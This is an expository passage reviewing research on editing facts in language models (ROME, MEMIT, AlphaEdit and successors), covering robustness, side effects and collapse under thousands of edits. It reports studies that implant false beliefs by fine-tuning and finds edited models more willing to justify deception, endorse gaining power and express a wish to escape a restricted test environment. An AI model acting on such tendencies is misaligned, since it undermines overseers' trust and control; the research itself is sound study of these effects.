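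Programming gives a stricter test because a computer can check whether a program uses the intended change. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (Chhetri, Siddique and Farooq, 2025) tested five editors, including ROME and MEMIT, on three code-writing models of about 7 billion weights. Each edit was meant to make the model replace an outdated function with a new one. The researchers removed the old functions from the test environment and invented the new ones, so no model could have seen the new functions in training.

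The models adopted the change correctly in only about 6% of cases. Faulty attempts to use the new function were much more common than correct ones. Most of the programs that passed the tests avoided both functions and solved the task another way. A test that checked only whether the program ran correctly would have counted these workarounds as successful edits.

This result is stronger evidence about the limits of editing than about facts, because ROME and MEMIT were designed to change the object of a fact triple, and using a function correctly also requires knowing its arguments and where it fits in a program.

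### Evidence in favour of editing

HalluEditBench, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, tests editing on a model's real mistakes. For each of three models, they selected about 2,000 questions it had answered wrongly, so every correct answer after editing is a gain. FT-M corrected around 60% of these errors for two of the models, and ROME and MEMIT generally ranked above it.

They also challenged the edited models for up to ten turns with statements such as "Your answer to the original question is wrong." On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, scores for facts written by ROME and MEMIT barely changed. Facts supplied in the prompt had scored higher on the original questions, but the models abandoned them more easily. This is an advantage of changing the weights, but it depends on the model. On Llama-2-7B, every method's score dropped sharply. The score is the share of "Yes" replies, so a model that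 tends to agree would also do well. On chained questions, most editors scored below the unedited model.

Newer editors have improved on the near-total failure at 1,000 edits. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, wrote 1,000 zsRE facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored the result in several ways:

| Method | Teacher forcing | Free answer, exact match | Free answer, judged by a model | New answer chosen in multiple choice |
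|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% | 37.3% |

The multiple-choice question lists the old answer next to the new one. RLEdit and UltraEdit changed what the model wrote but barely changed which option it chose, a pattern that Gu and colleagues call "surface compliance". AlphaEdit passed both the written and multiple-choice tests, so a large set of edits can change more than the wording of an answer, but AlphaEdit also did the most damage to unrelated answers.

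AlphaEdit's new facts were still easy to override. When a passage supporting the old answer came before the question, the edited model chose the new answer about 6% of the time, compared with 14% for the unedited model. Some drop is normal because models are supposed to use the text they are given, but the edited model started much higher and still ended lower than the unedited one. Reversing an edit with another edit also does not restore the earlier version. After Gu and colleagues edited the same facts to false answers and then back again, AlphaEdit's multiple-choice score was 56.8%, well below the 79.4% after the first round.

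### Is a changed answer a changed belief?

Belief revision is the philosophical problem of how a rational person should adjust their other beliefs when they accept a new one. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) argues that editing research takes on this problem without a sound theoretical basis. It lists twelve open problems, some about whether language models have beliefs that can be edited.

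Another difficulty is that an edit request often does not specify what else should change. If an edit moves Rome from Italy to France, whether Romans now speak French depends on how long ago the border moved, and the triple does not include that. One MQuAKE chain makes the engineer James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The expected answer to a question about the city where the creator's employer is headquartered is then "Beijing", but it is unclear whether a model that fails this question has reasoned badly. This objection applies much less to real updates, since the identity of a new prime minister's spouse is a matter of fact, and edited models failed those questions too.

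One way to answer the doubt about beliefs is to define belief by its effects. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) test whether a model uses an implanted fact in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents true statements. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. To test the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, they had the model write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs.

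By this standard, AlphaEdit's edits were shallow. They often changed one aspect of a fact without affecting related tasks, and they failed under pressure. The test was harder than the usual tests of AlphaEdit, because Slocum and colleagues had to break a detailed story into many single-sentence edits.

Fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents that treated the false fact as true worked much better. The models used the fact in new tasks and usually defended it through a four-turn debate. Claims that contradicted basic science were less stable. A model trained on documents that said gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. The objection therefore applies more strongly to small, targeted edits than to weight changes in general.

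Unedited models are also only partly consistent. Before any edit, GPT-J could recall every fact in MQuAKE's chains of real changes but answered only about a third of the questions correctly. Huang and colleagues found that unedited models answered a question wrongly in one wording and correctly in another. A fairer standard for an edited fact is how well the same model uses comparable facts it learned in training. Single edits with ROME and MEMIT often come close to that standard on direct questions but fall well short on questions that require reasoning from the new fact.

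## What else changes when a few facts are edited?

Editing a single fact also changes how a model responds to other prompts, usually slightly but occasionally severely. The edit affects any key that overlaps with the edited one, as the two-dimensional ROME example showed. Side effects range from wrong answers about similar subjects to an inability to write coherent text. The usual specificity tests miss some of the worst damage.

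### Spill onto other subjects

An edit can spread the new answer to subjects that should have kept the old one. Suppose someone edits a model to give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited model should still complete "The native language of Montesquieu is" with "French". On neighbouring prompts like this one, ROME lowered specificity by only about three to four points, which suggests that the new answer seldom spread.

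An edit changes answers about unrelated subjects much more when the prompt also mentions the edited subject. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, used ROME to make a small GPT-2 model place the Louvre in Rome. If the text mentioned the Louvre first, the model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Related words such as "Vatican" also became more likely. They call this the problem of "loud facts".

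They built CounterFact+ to measure this. It puts the edited statement in front of each neighbouring prompt, so the Montesquieu prompt begins with "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English." The table gives the percentage of neighbouring prompts for which the true answer was still more likely than the new one when edits were made one at a time.

| Model and method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
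|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 78 | 52 |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 76 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 83 | 63 |
| GPT-J, constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 79 | 33 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The edits explain only part of the drop, since unedited GPT-J also lost 20 points, possibly because language models tend to repeat what they have just read. GPT-J lost 46 points after a ROME edit and 42 after a MEMIT edit. Constrained fine-tuning did the least damage on the harder test, but it is also worse at applying a new fact to rephrased prompts.

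Few users would state a false fact and then ask about something similar, but conversations often move from one subject to a related one, which could trigger the same effect. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues did not test conversations.

### Two edits to one subject

A second edit to the same subject can undo the first. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, illustrate this with a basketball player called James. One edit moves him from the Lakers to the Warriors, and another changes his citizenship from American to English. The edited model gives the new citizenship but names Phoenix as his team instead of the Warriors.

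CounterFact has only 1.1 records per subject on average, so it rarely tests what happens when several edits share a subject. Duan and colleagues built the S2RKE benchmark, which has 22,064 records about 4,503 subjects, or 4.9 per subject. They ran six editing methods on three models, once with all the edits about one subject and once with a different subject for each edit. ROME, MEMIT and a related locate-and-edit method, PMET, did much worse when the edits shared a subject. Sharing a subject made little difference to the other methods, including MEND and fine-tuning, but they were less effective to begin with.

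The cause is the shared key, which also weakens MEMIT's batches of facts about one subject. Duan and colleagues compared pairs of edits to the same subject in GPT-J and found that the cosine similarity of the keys was close to 1, the value for vectors that point in the same direction. When edits are made in sequence, the later one tends to override the earlier one. ROME's second edit sets the output for the shared key to the second value, and its search for that value does nothing to protect the first new fact.

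In a pilot test with MEMIT, the number of edits per subject had no visible effect on specificity or on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. Checking unrelated answers will therefore not reveal the lost edit, so an evaluator has to retest the earlier edits after each new one.

### Distorted relationships between facts

Some facts belong to a larger structure, such as the order of the months. In Llama 3.1 405B, the internal vectors for the months form a rough ring. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* that an edit can break up such a structure, and proposed that this distortion explains why editing damages other knowledge.

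They first trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities, arranged in three circular orders. Each fact gives the entity that is one to four places away from another, clockwise or anticlockwise. The model recalled between 94% and 99% of the facts in each order. It could also work out facts that were missing from its training data, and its internal vectors formed rings.

The researchers then made ROME edits and measured how far the distances between the entities' vectors changed:

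$$R = \frac{\|D_{\text{edited}} - D_{\text{original}}\|}{\|D_{\text{original}}\|}$$

Here $D$ is a table of the distances between every pair of entities. When an edit replaced the correct entity with the one next to it, $R$ was about 1.8 and recall of other facts fell by about 2 points. When the replacement was two places away, $R$ rose to about 22 and recall fell by about 67 points. Each edit concerned only one of the three circular orders, but recall fell in all of them. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered recall by about 22 points on average.

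To look for the same effect in a real language model, Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to make 36 false edits about months in Llama 3 8B Instruct. For example, eight months after January is September, but an edit might change the answer to August, July or June. The further the false month was from the true one, the more the ring of months broke up and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning test.

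The toy results probably exaggerate the danger of ordinary edits, because every fact in the toy world is tied to many others and the model has only two layers. The Llama test is closer to practice, but it concentrated 36 false statements on one small structure, the 12 months. Distortion and lost accuracy also rose together, which does not prove that one caused the other. Still, the results suggest that an edit is riskier when the new answer is far from the old one in the model's internal representation.

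### Single edits that disable a model

Some ROME edits immediately ruin a model. Gupta and colleagues found these edits in long editing sequences and called them "disabling edits". The same edits also broke a model that had not been edited before. They successfully wrote the new fact, but moved the weights about a thousand times as far as a normal edit does.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, looked for single edits that disable a model. They applied ROME to CounterFact records one at a time, always starting from the original model, and found 77 disabling edits for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J (about 0.4% of the dataset) and 21 for Llama-2-7B. One of these edits changed the creator of *Minecraft* from Microsoft to IBM, and another made Canada a member of FIFA instead of NATO. True updates can also disable a model. GPT-J produced meaningless text after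 a ROME edit stating that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter.

The most damaging edit to GPT-J cut its accuracy from 75.4% to 51.9% on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, where guessing gives 50%. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 61.4% to zero.

Most of these failures come from a mismatch between ROME's published formula and its code. The formula uses a single key $k_*$, averaged over several random prefixes. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the code used this average in some places and the key without any prefix, here called $k_s$, in others:

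$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_s)(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^Tk_s}$$

The denominator is always positive and rarely tiny if both of its keys are $k_*$, but if the keys differ, it can come close to zero, and dividing by it makes the weight change enormous.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows the result. As before, $W$ is the identity, $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25,\ 1)$ and $v_* = (3, 1)$. Suppose that the key without a prefix is $k_s = (4,\ -0.9)$. The denominator is then $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, and

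$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{0.1}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-1.5&-10\\4.75&20\end{pmatrix}$$

The key $k_s$ gives exactly $(3, 1)$, so the edit passes a test on that key. But the output for the rarer key $(0, 1)$ is now $(-10, 20)$, compared with $(1.6, 1)$ after a correct ROME edit.

The mismatch is harmless for most subjects, but *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) showed that it causes trouble in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. The first token of a text has an unusual internal representation in these models, perhaps because it has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its key without a prefix differs sharply from its average key with prefixes. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for disabling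 edits and 9.6 for normal ones.

Llama and Mistral models avoid this problem because they place a special token before every text. When the researchers removed that token, the models collapsed too. The 21 failures in Llama-2-7B instead involve subjects that end in a full stop, such as "Joe Garagiola Sr.", and their cause is still unknown.

The corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout. Across 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, it raised generalisation from 96.3% to 99.1% and specificity from 75.8% to 80.6%. When Gupta and colleagues applied the same 5,000 edits in sequence, the combined score was 80.2 with r-ROME and 57.5 with the original code. Some of ROME's poor record in long sequences is therefore due to a programming error, though r-ROME still degrades a model gradually.

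For the subjects that used to cause collapse, the correction protects the model but often fails to install the fact. Efficacy on these cases was 5% in GPT-2 XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama-2-7B. The corrected edit is stored under the averaged key, and a prompt that begins with the subject does not produce that key. Adding random text before the prompt raised efficacy to 91–100%, but generalisation was still at most 33%.

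### What specificity tests miss

A disabled model can still get a perfect specificity score. The *Butterfly Effect* paper compares two ROME edits to GPT-2 XL:

| Edit | Specificity | Perplexity | PIQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of Motion: Apple to Microsoft | 1 | 6,275 | 54.6% |
| Headquarters of Vanderbilt University: Nashville to Toronto | 0 | 68 | 70.8% |

The first edit wrecked the model, while the second left its general abilities intact. The specificity scores suggest the opposite because the test uses a few short completions, which cannot represent everything a model does. Fluency scores were close to normal after both edits, but perplexity detected the collapse. Yang and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity as a quick check after each edit, since it takes only a small sample of ordinary sentences. They intend it for detecting drastic changes, not small differences in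 ability.

Guo and Guo note that editing research has traditionally tested specificity on unrelated prompts. But MEMIT's damage to neighbouring answers barely showed up on zsRE's random questions.

The way researchers score the answers hides further changes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, object to comparing an edited model's answers with a fixed correct answer. The unedited model may not have given that answer either, or may have worded it differently, for example "MIT" instead of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". When they asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of zsRE's specificity questions before any editing, its answers matched the dataset's only about 33% of the time. On the questions it got wrong, it still scored 37.6% under teacher forcing.

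They then wrote 2,000 CounterFact facts into the same model with MEMIT, varying the weight $\lambda$ that protects old knowledge. Scores on a good measure of specificity should get worse as $\lambda$ falls.

| $\lambda$ | True answer beats the new one | Most likely next token unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| 15,000 (the usual value) | 87.7% | 76.8% |
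| 150 | 87.1% | 74.1% |

The standard score barely changed, but the model's most likely next token changed for up to a quarter of the prompts. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the edited model directly with the original, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence or the overlap between their most likely next tokens.

Their figures come from large batches, so they do not show how much a few edits would change. A different next token can also be harmless, for instance if the model starts its answer with a name instead of "The". The objection to the standard score still stands, since the score stayed almost constant while the model's outputs changed. *KLOD* (August 2026), a fine-tuning editor, applies similar reasoning to the editing itself by trying to limit shifts in the probabilities of outputs that the edit does not target.

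### Comparing free text after ten edits

All of these tests require someone to decide in advance what to look for. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, developed a method that searches for differences nobody has predicted. It works in several steps:

1. It sorts a large set of prompts into groups by topic and has both versions of the model answer the same prompts in free text.
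2. For each group, a language model reads 20 answers from each version and writes a short description of how they differ.
3. A second language model, the judge, sees that description and one answer to a prompt that played no part in writing it. Without knowing which version produced the answer, the judge rates from 0 to 100 how well it fits the description of the original model.
4. A statistical test checks whether the judge's ratings separate the two versions better than chance.
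5. A language model groups the descriptions that pass into broader themes.

The AUC measures how well the judge's ratings separate the two versions. It is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen answer from the original model higher than a randomly chosen answer from the edited model. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

Testing many descriptions creates a risk of false discoveries. With 135 descriptions and a 5% threshold, about seven would pass by chance even if the two versions were identical. Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which ranks the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank $i$ for which

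$$p_{(i)} \leq \frac{i}{M} \times 0.05$$

It accepts every description up to that rank. This limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted descriptions to about 5%.

The researchers first tested the method on differences they had created themselves by instructing one copy of a model to adopt a persona, such as someone who wants power or believes in Hinduism. In four runs for each of 36 personas, the method always produced at least one description that matched the hidden instruction, even though the researchers left out the prompts about that persona.

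They then used ROME to make ten edits in sequence to Llama 3 8B. The edits, taken from zsRE, concerned obscure facts, such as the year the Kh-58 missile entered service. One changed the city where Abel Seyler lived when he died to Tirana, the capital of Albania. By the usual measures, the edits worked. Average accuracy on the edited questions rose from 36% to 98%, with the same result on rephrasings. The score for neighbouring facts was 80%, which suggests the edits also affected some of those facts.

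The comparison of free text found many more differences. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Prompts | Descriptions tested | Descriptions validated | Mean AUC of validated descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: statements about values and personality | 135 | 41.0 | 0.626 |
| BOLD: openings of Wikipedia sentences | 50 | 37.3 | 0.709 |
| TruthfulQA: questions that invite misconceptions | 15 | 12.7 | 0.705 |

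In a conventional yes/no test on the Persona statements, the probability of agreeing with a statement changed by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. The edited model gave much the same answers but explained them differently.

The clearest change was a drift towards Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. When a prompt was about an entertainer, the edited model often described the person as a political exile, a prisoner or an assassination victim. It also tended to turn open questions into questionnaires or clinical assessments, and it was more willing to justify harm or deception and to endorse gaining power.

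Support for these themes varies. The description of entertainers as political figures had an AUC of 0.877, and the edits plausibly explain it, since they included Tirana, Tajikistan and a Soviet missile. The ethical changes were much harder to detect. A description of the edited model as more willing to treat deception as a means to good ends had an AUC of 0.583. Another, about wanting to escape from a restricted test environment, had an AUC of 0.584 on its own topic but 0.492 on other topics, which is no better than guessing. Each description also combines several claims, and the test does not show which of them helped the judge. The evidence that these edits made the model less ethical is therefore suggestive at best.

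The experiment also covers only one model and one set of ten facts. Each of the three runs used new text samples but the same edits. Editing other facts might cause drift towards other topics, or very little drift. ROME is meant for single edits, although it still scored well after ten in the MEMIT paper's tests on GPT-J. MEMIT or a newer editor might have done less damage.

The number of validated differences depends heavily on the judge. In a comparison of judges, the main judge, a Qwen model, validated an average of 29.3 descriptions per prompt set, while judges from Google and OpenAI averaged 14.0 and 16.7. In a separate test on the Persona prompts, the Google judge validated only 9 of 135 descriptions under the standard settings.

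Another test suggests that the method does not simply invent differences. Pope and colleagues applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and none of the 135 Persona descriptions passed. On BOLD, an average of 10 out of 50 passed, mostly because the model had become vaguer and less accurate about people and organisations. The result of a comparison therefore depends on the prompts as well as the judge. All three judges found differences for the ten ROME edits, so the evidence that side effects exist is stronger than the evidence for the figure of 41.

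## What happens after hundreds or thousands of edits, and do newer editors prevent it?

After ten ROME edits, Llama 3 8B could still write coherent text. After hundreds or thousands of sequential ROME or MEMIT edits, a model loses many of the new facts and eventually can no longer write coherent text. Newer editors delay this collapse, and some keep a model's scores on general tests almost level through 10,000 edits or more. Most of the evidence for them comes from short factual questions, on models with at most 8 billion weights.

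### The first tests of long sequences

In the 2024 study that introduced the term "disabling edits", Gupta and colleagues drew four random samples of 1,000 facts from CounterFact and wrote them into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, one fact at a time. No sample edited the same subject twice, so the new facts did not contradict each other. ROME damaged the models in two phases. At first nearly every new edit worked, but the model slowly forgot earlier edits and its answers about neighbouring subjects got worse. Then, after between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model forget almost all the earlier ones, and new edits began to fail.

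Scores on four language tasks, such as judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases, fell in the same two phases. The error in ROME's code explains many of the abrupt failures, but MEMIT went through both phases too. Constrained fine-tuning caused only a gradual decline in these scores, but the model never retained more than a handful of earlier edits.

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied how many edits a model can take before its general abilities decline. They edited Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several other models one fact at a time, then tested exam knowledge, arithmetic and common-sense reasoning. With most editors, Llama-2-7B kept its original scores for fewer than 20 edits. With some editors, scores fell rapidly by about 100 edits, while PMET, a relative of MEMIT, did little damage even after hundreds. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT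 or PMET, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters, a failure the researchers call the "muting effect".

Performance declined more slowly in models with instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests. In a comparison of models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, larger models also withstood ROME better, but size made no clear difference for MEMIT. A few dozen edits were enough to lower scores on two safety tests. One measures whether a model avoids common misconceptions and the other whether it recognises toxic statements, so they are weak evidence about whether an edited model still refuses dangerous requests.

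### Why the damage builds up

Suppose an operator uses MEMIT's formula for one edit at a time. Edit number $t$ then changes the matrix to

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + r_tk_t^T\left(C_0 + k_tk_t^T\right)^{-1}$$

where $k_t$ is the new fact's key and $r_t$ the gap between the value it should produce and the value it produces now. $C_0$ holds the key statistics of the original model, so it does not protect the facts already written. It also goes out of date, because an edit in a lower layer alters the keys that reach the layers above.

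How quickly the changes add up depends on their directions. If each of $n$ changes has length 1 and every pair has cosine similarity $c$, their sum has length

$$\sqrt{n + n(n-1)c}$$

| Number of changes | Unrelated ($c = 0$) | $c = 0.01$ | $c = 0.1$ | Same direction ($c = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 14 | 33 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 105 | 318 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,005 | 3,164 | 10,000 |

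Ten thousand changes in unrelated directions move the weights only as far as 100 changes in the same direction. A similarity of 0.01 between changes would look negligible in any one pair, but it makes the total movement about ten times as large.

Li and Chu (2025), in *AdaEdit*, measured the growth in Llama-2-7B. They tracked the norm of an edited matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

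| Edits | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117 | 117 |
| 10 | 118 | 117 |
| 50 | 143 | 118 |
| 100 | 269 | 122 |
| 500 | | 6,307 |
| 1,000 | | 9,291 |

With MEMIT, the largest single weight rose from 0.7 to about 200. The first 100 edits raised the norm by 5, while the next 400 raised it by more than 6,000, so those 400 must have had an average length of at least 15. This makes it unlikely that equal changes simply added up, and the edits apparently grew larger. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because keys and gaps can grow along with the weights once a model is close to collapse. Larger gaps lead to larger changes, which distort the next keys further.

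An edited layer whose weights have grown fiftyfold can also output vectors far outside the range that later layers received in training. Those later layers are unchanged, but they can't process the new inputs. Li and Chu's plots of hidden states before and after editing show such a shift.

### AlphaEdit and its unused directions

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restrict each change to directions that the old keys do not use. If a change $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K_0 = 0$, then

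$$(W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0$$

and every old key keeps its output, however large the change. The set of directions with this property is the null space of the old keys.

To find it, AlphaEdit splits $K_0K_0^T$ into its eigenvectors, which are independent directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the old keys use it. The method keeps the eigenvectors $U_0$ whose eigenvalues are close to zero and forms the projection matrix $P = U_0U_0^T$. Multiplying a weight change by $P$ removes its effect on all other directions. The best remaining change is

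$$\Delta = RK_1^TP\left(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

Here $K_1$ and $R$ are the new keys and their gaps, as in MEMIT, and $\lambda$ limits the size of the change. $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, so AlphaEdit also protects facts it has already written.

The two-dimensional example needs one adjustment, since both of its directions were in use. Suppose that all old keys point in the first direction, so that

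$$K_0K_0^T = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $W$ is still the identity, and the key $(1, 1)$ should give $(3, 1)$. With no earlier edits and a negligible $\lambda$, the formula gives

$$W + \Delta = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The edited key now returns exactly $(3, 1)$, and the old key $(1, 0)$ still returns $(1, 0)$. In the earlier example, ROME moved that output to $(1.4, 0)$. The side effect is entirely on the key $(0, 1)$, whose output moves from $(0, 1)$ to $(2, 1)$.

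In a real model few directions are completely empty, so AlphaEdit treats every eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero, even though directions just under that cut-off still carry some old knowledge. If the second direction in the example had its earlier weight of 1 and the editor used it anyway, the weighted disturbance would be $1 \times 2^2 = 4$, more than ROME's 3.2. The free space is also finite. In the example, every further fact has to use the same direction, so a second fact can easily conflict with the first.

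### Repeating the AlphaEdit experiments

Fang and colleagues tested 2,000 edits on three models and tracked general abilities up to 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the 2,000-edit experiments in batches of 100 and obtained nearly the same efficacy, generalisation and specificity. They then continued to 10,000 edits. The table gives their CounterFact results, scored by the lenient rule.

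| Edits | Llama-3-8B efficacy | Llama-3-8B specificity | GPT-J efficacy | GPT-J specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 | 89.5 | 15.7 | 83.4 |
| 2,000 | 99.3 | 69.0 | 99.8 | 75.7 |
| 5,000 | 49.0 | 49.5 | 48.3 | 51.4 |
| 10,000 | 69.4 | 52.9 | 97.8 | 62.2 |

On CounterFact, Llama-3-8B's specificity had already fallen by 20 points after 2,000 edits, although the projection should leave old knowledge untouched. This is guaranteed only for the sampled keys, and CounterFact tests specificity on subjects that resemble the edited ones. Specificity did not fall on zsRE, which tests it with random questions.

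By 5,000 edits, all the scores were close to 50%, the level expected from guessing. GPT-J's later recovery is puzzling because accumulated damage should not repair itself. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the model really stabilised or the evaluation was misleading. GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-3B did not recover.

General abilities in Llama-3-8B also declined after several thousand edits. Its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its result on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that sound unsafe, held until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. The original experiments stopped at 3,000 edits, before these declines appeared.

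The edited models also wrote incoherent text, even after 2,000 edits, while their probability scores matched those in the original paper. The released code for generating text caused part of the problem, but fixing it did not make the output coherent, and Suresh and Hariharan could not determine the remaining cause. AlphaEdit did well on free-form answers in the test by Gu, Huang and colleagues, which suggests that it does not always ruin generation.

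Results on newer models varied widely. On Qwen2.5-3B, AlphaEdit reached 99.8% efficacy and specificity fell by only four points. On Gemma-2-2B, efficacy was 45%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is an extra normalisation step after Gemma's MLP layer, which rescales the edit before it reaches the hidden state. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but the unedited Phi-3 scored only about 2% on zsRE and gave "Paris" and "Berlin" roughly equal probability in a check of its basic knowledge, which suggests a problem with the test as much as with the editor.

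*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) likewise found that most earlier editors broke down beyond 5,000 edits. Its method limits "knowledge leakage", the disturbance of old knowledge that AlphaEdit's projection fails to prevent, and protects earlier edits more strictly. It remained effective at 10,000 CounterFact edits on a Llama 3 model. Other editors also lasted for 10,000 edits with this stricter protection, so protecting past edits may matter more than the projection.

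### Making a sequence match one batch

A single MEMIT batch of 10,000 edits works where 10,000 separate MEMIT edits fail. Liu and colleagues, in their analysis of sequential editing, showed that a different update rule can remove this gap. Let $A_t$ be the sum of $C_0$ and $k_ik_i^T$ for all edits so far. With equal weight on old and new associations, their rule simplifies to

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + (v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^TA_t^{-1}$$

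After each edit, this rule gives the same matrix as a single batch of all the edits so far. The operator only has to keep $A_t$, whose size does not grow with the number of facts. Unlike repeated MEMIT, the rule includes the keys of earlier edits in $A_t$ and uses the bracket to subtract what those edits already contribute to the new key's output. AlphaEdit and similar "history-regularised" editors also include the earlier keys but, according to the analysis, do not make this subtraction.

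A model with a single weight shows how the three update rules differ. The weight starts at 1, $C_0$ is 1, and every key is 1. The target output is always 3, which is 2 more than the original model's output. Repeated MEMIT adds $2/(1+1) = 1$ to the weight with each edit. If the matrix also includes the earlier keys, edit $t$ adds $2/(t+1)$. The batch-equivalent rule brings the weight to $1 + 2t/(t+1)$ after $t$ edits.

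| Edits | Repeated MEMIT | With earlier keys | Batch-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 11 | 5.0 | 2.82 |
| 100 | 101 | 9.4 | 2.98 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 14.0 | 3.00 |

This is a worst case, since an editor that remeasured the gap after each edit would stop near 3. Liu and colleagues prove that the same three patterns (linear growth, logarithmic growth and a fixed ceiling) are upper limits on the weight norm in general. The proof assumes that keys and gaps stay within fixed bounds. This assumption no longer holds when a model is about to collapse, so the proof cannot be used to predict when a given model will fail.

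The experiments made 10,000 edits one at a time and scored them by the strict rule. The results followed the predicted order. MEMIT with protection for earlier keys worked for thousands of edits, but around the 6,000th its weight norm rose sharply and its accuracy on a sentiment test fell. Four methods, including AdaEdit, trim or project each update after computing it. When added to a version of AlphaEdit without the record of past keys, they let it last only a few hundred edits longer. With the batch-equivalent rule, Qwen3-8B gave 98.8% of the new CounterFact answers after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 72.5% to 70.5% between those points, and the norm of the most affected layer rose only from 170 to 212.

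After 10,000 edits, the same model gave the new answer to only 49.0% of rephrased prompts, and its locality score was 8.8%. Strict scoring explains some of the low locality, since unedited models can also score low under it. Locality was already only 11.3% after 1,000 edits.

Exact equivalence also requires the operator to keep a copy of the original weights and compute every key and target from it. The edited layers must have independent targets too, but MEMIT's do not, because each layer corrects what the lower ones left over. The rule is therefore an approximation for MEMIT, though it still performed well.

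### Normalising the gradients

RLEdit and UltraEdit stay effective for tens of thousands of edits without keeping any record of old keys. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a shared step they call lifelong normalisation. For each fact, the editor takes the key and the gradient at the layer's output, as MEND does. It then subtracts a running mean from each and divides by a running standard deviation, both calculated over all edits so far.

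This helps because subtracting the mean removes the part that all the edits' gradients have in common, which would otherwise build up. For example, the gradients $(11, 1)$, $(11, -1)$, $(9, 1)$ and $(9, -1)$ point in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.97, and their sum has length 40. Their mean is $(10, 0)$ and the standard deviation is 1 in each direction. After normalisation they become $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, which are at right angles or opposite to one another and add up to zero.

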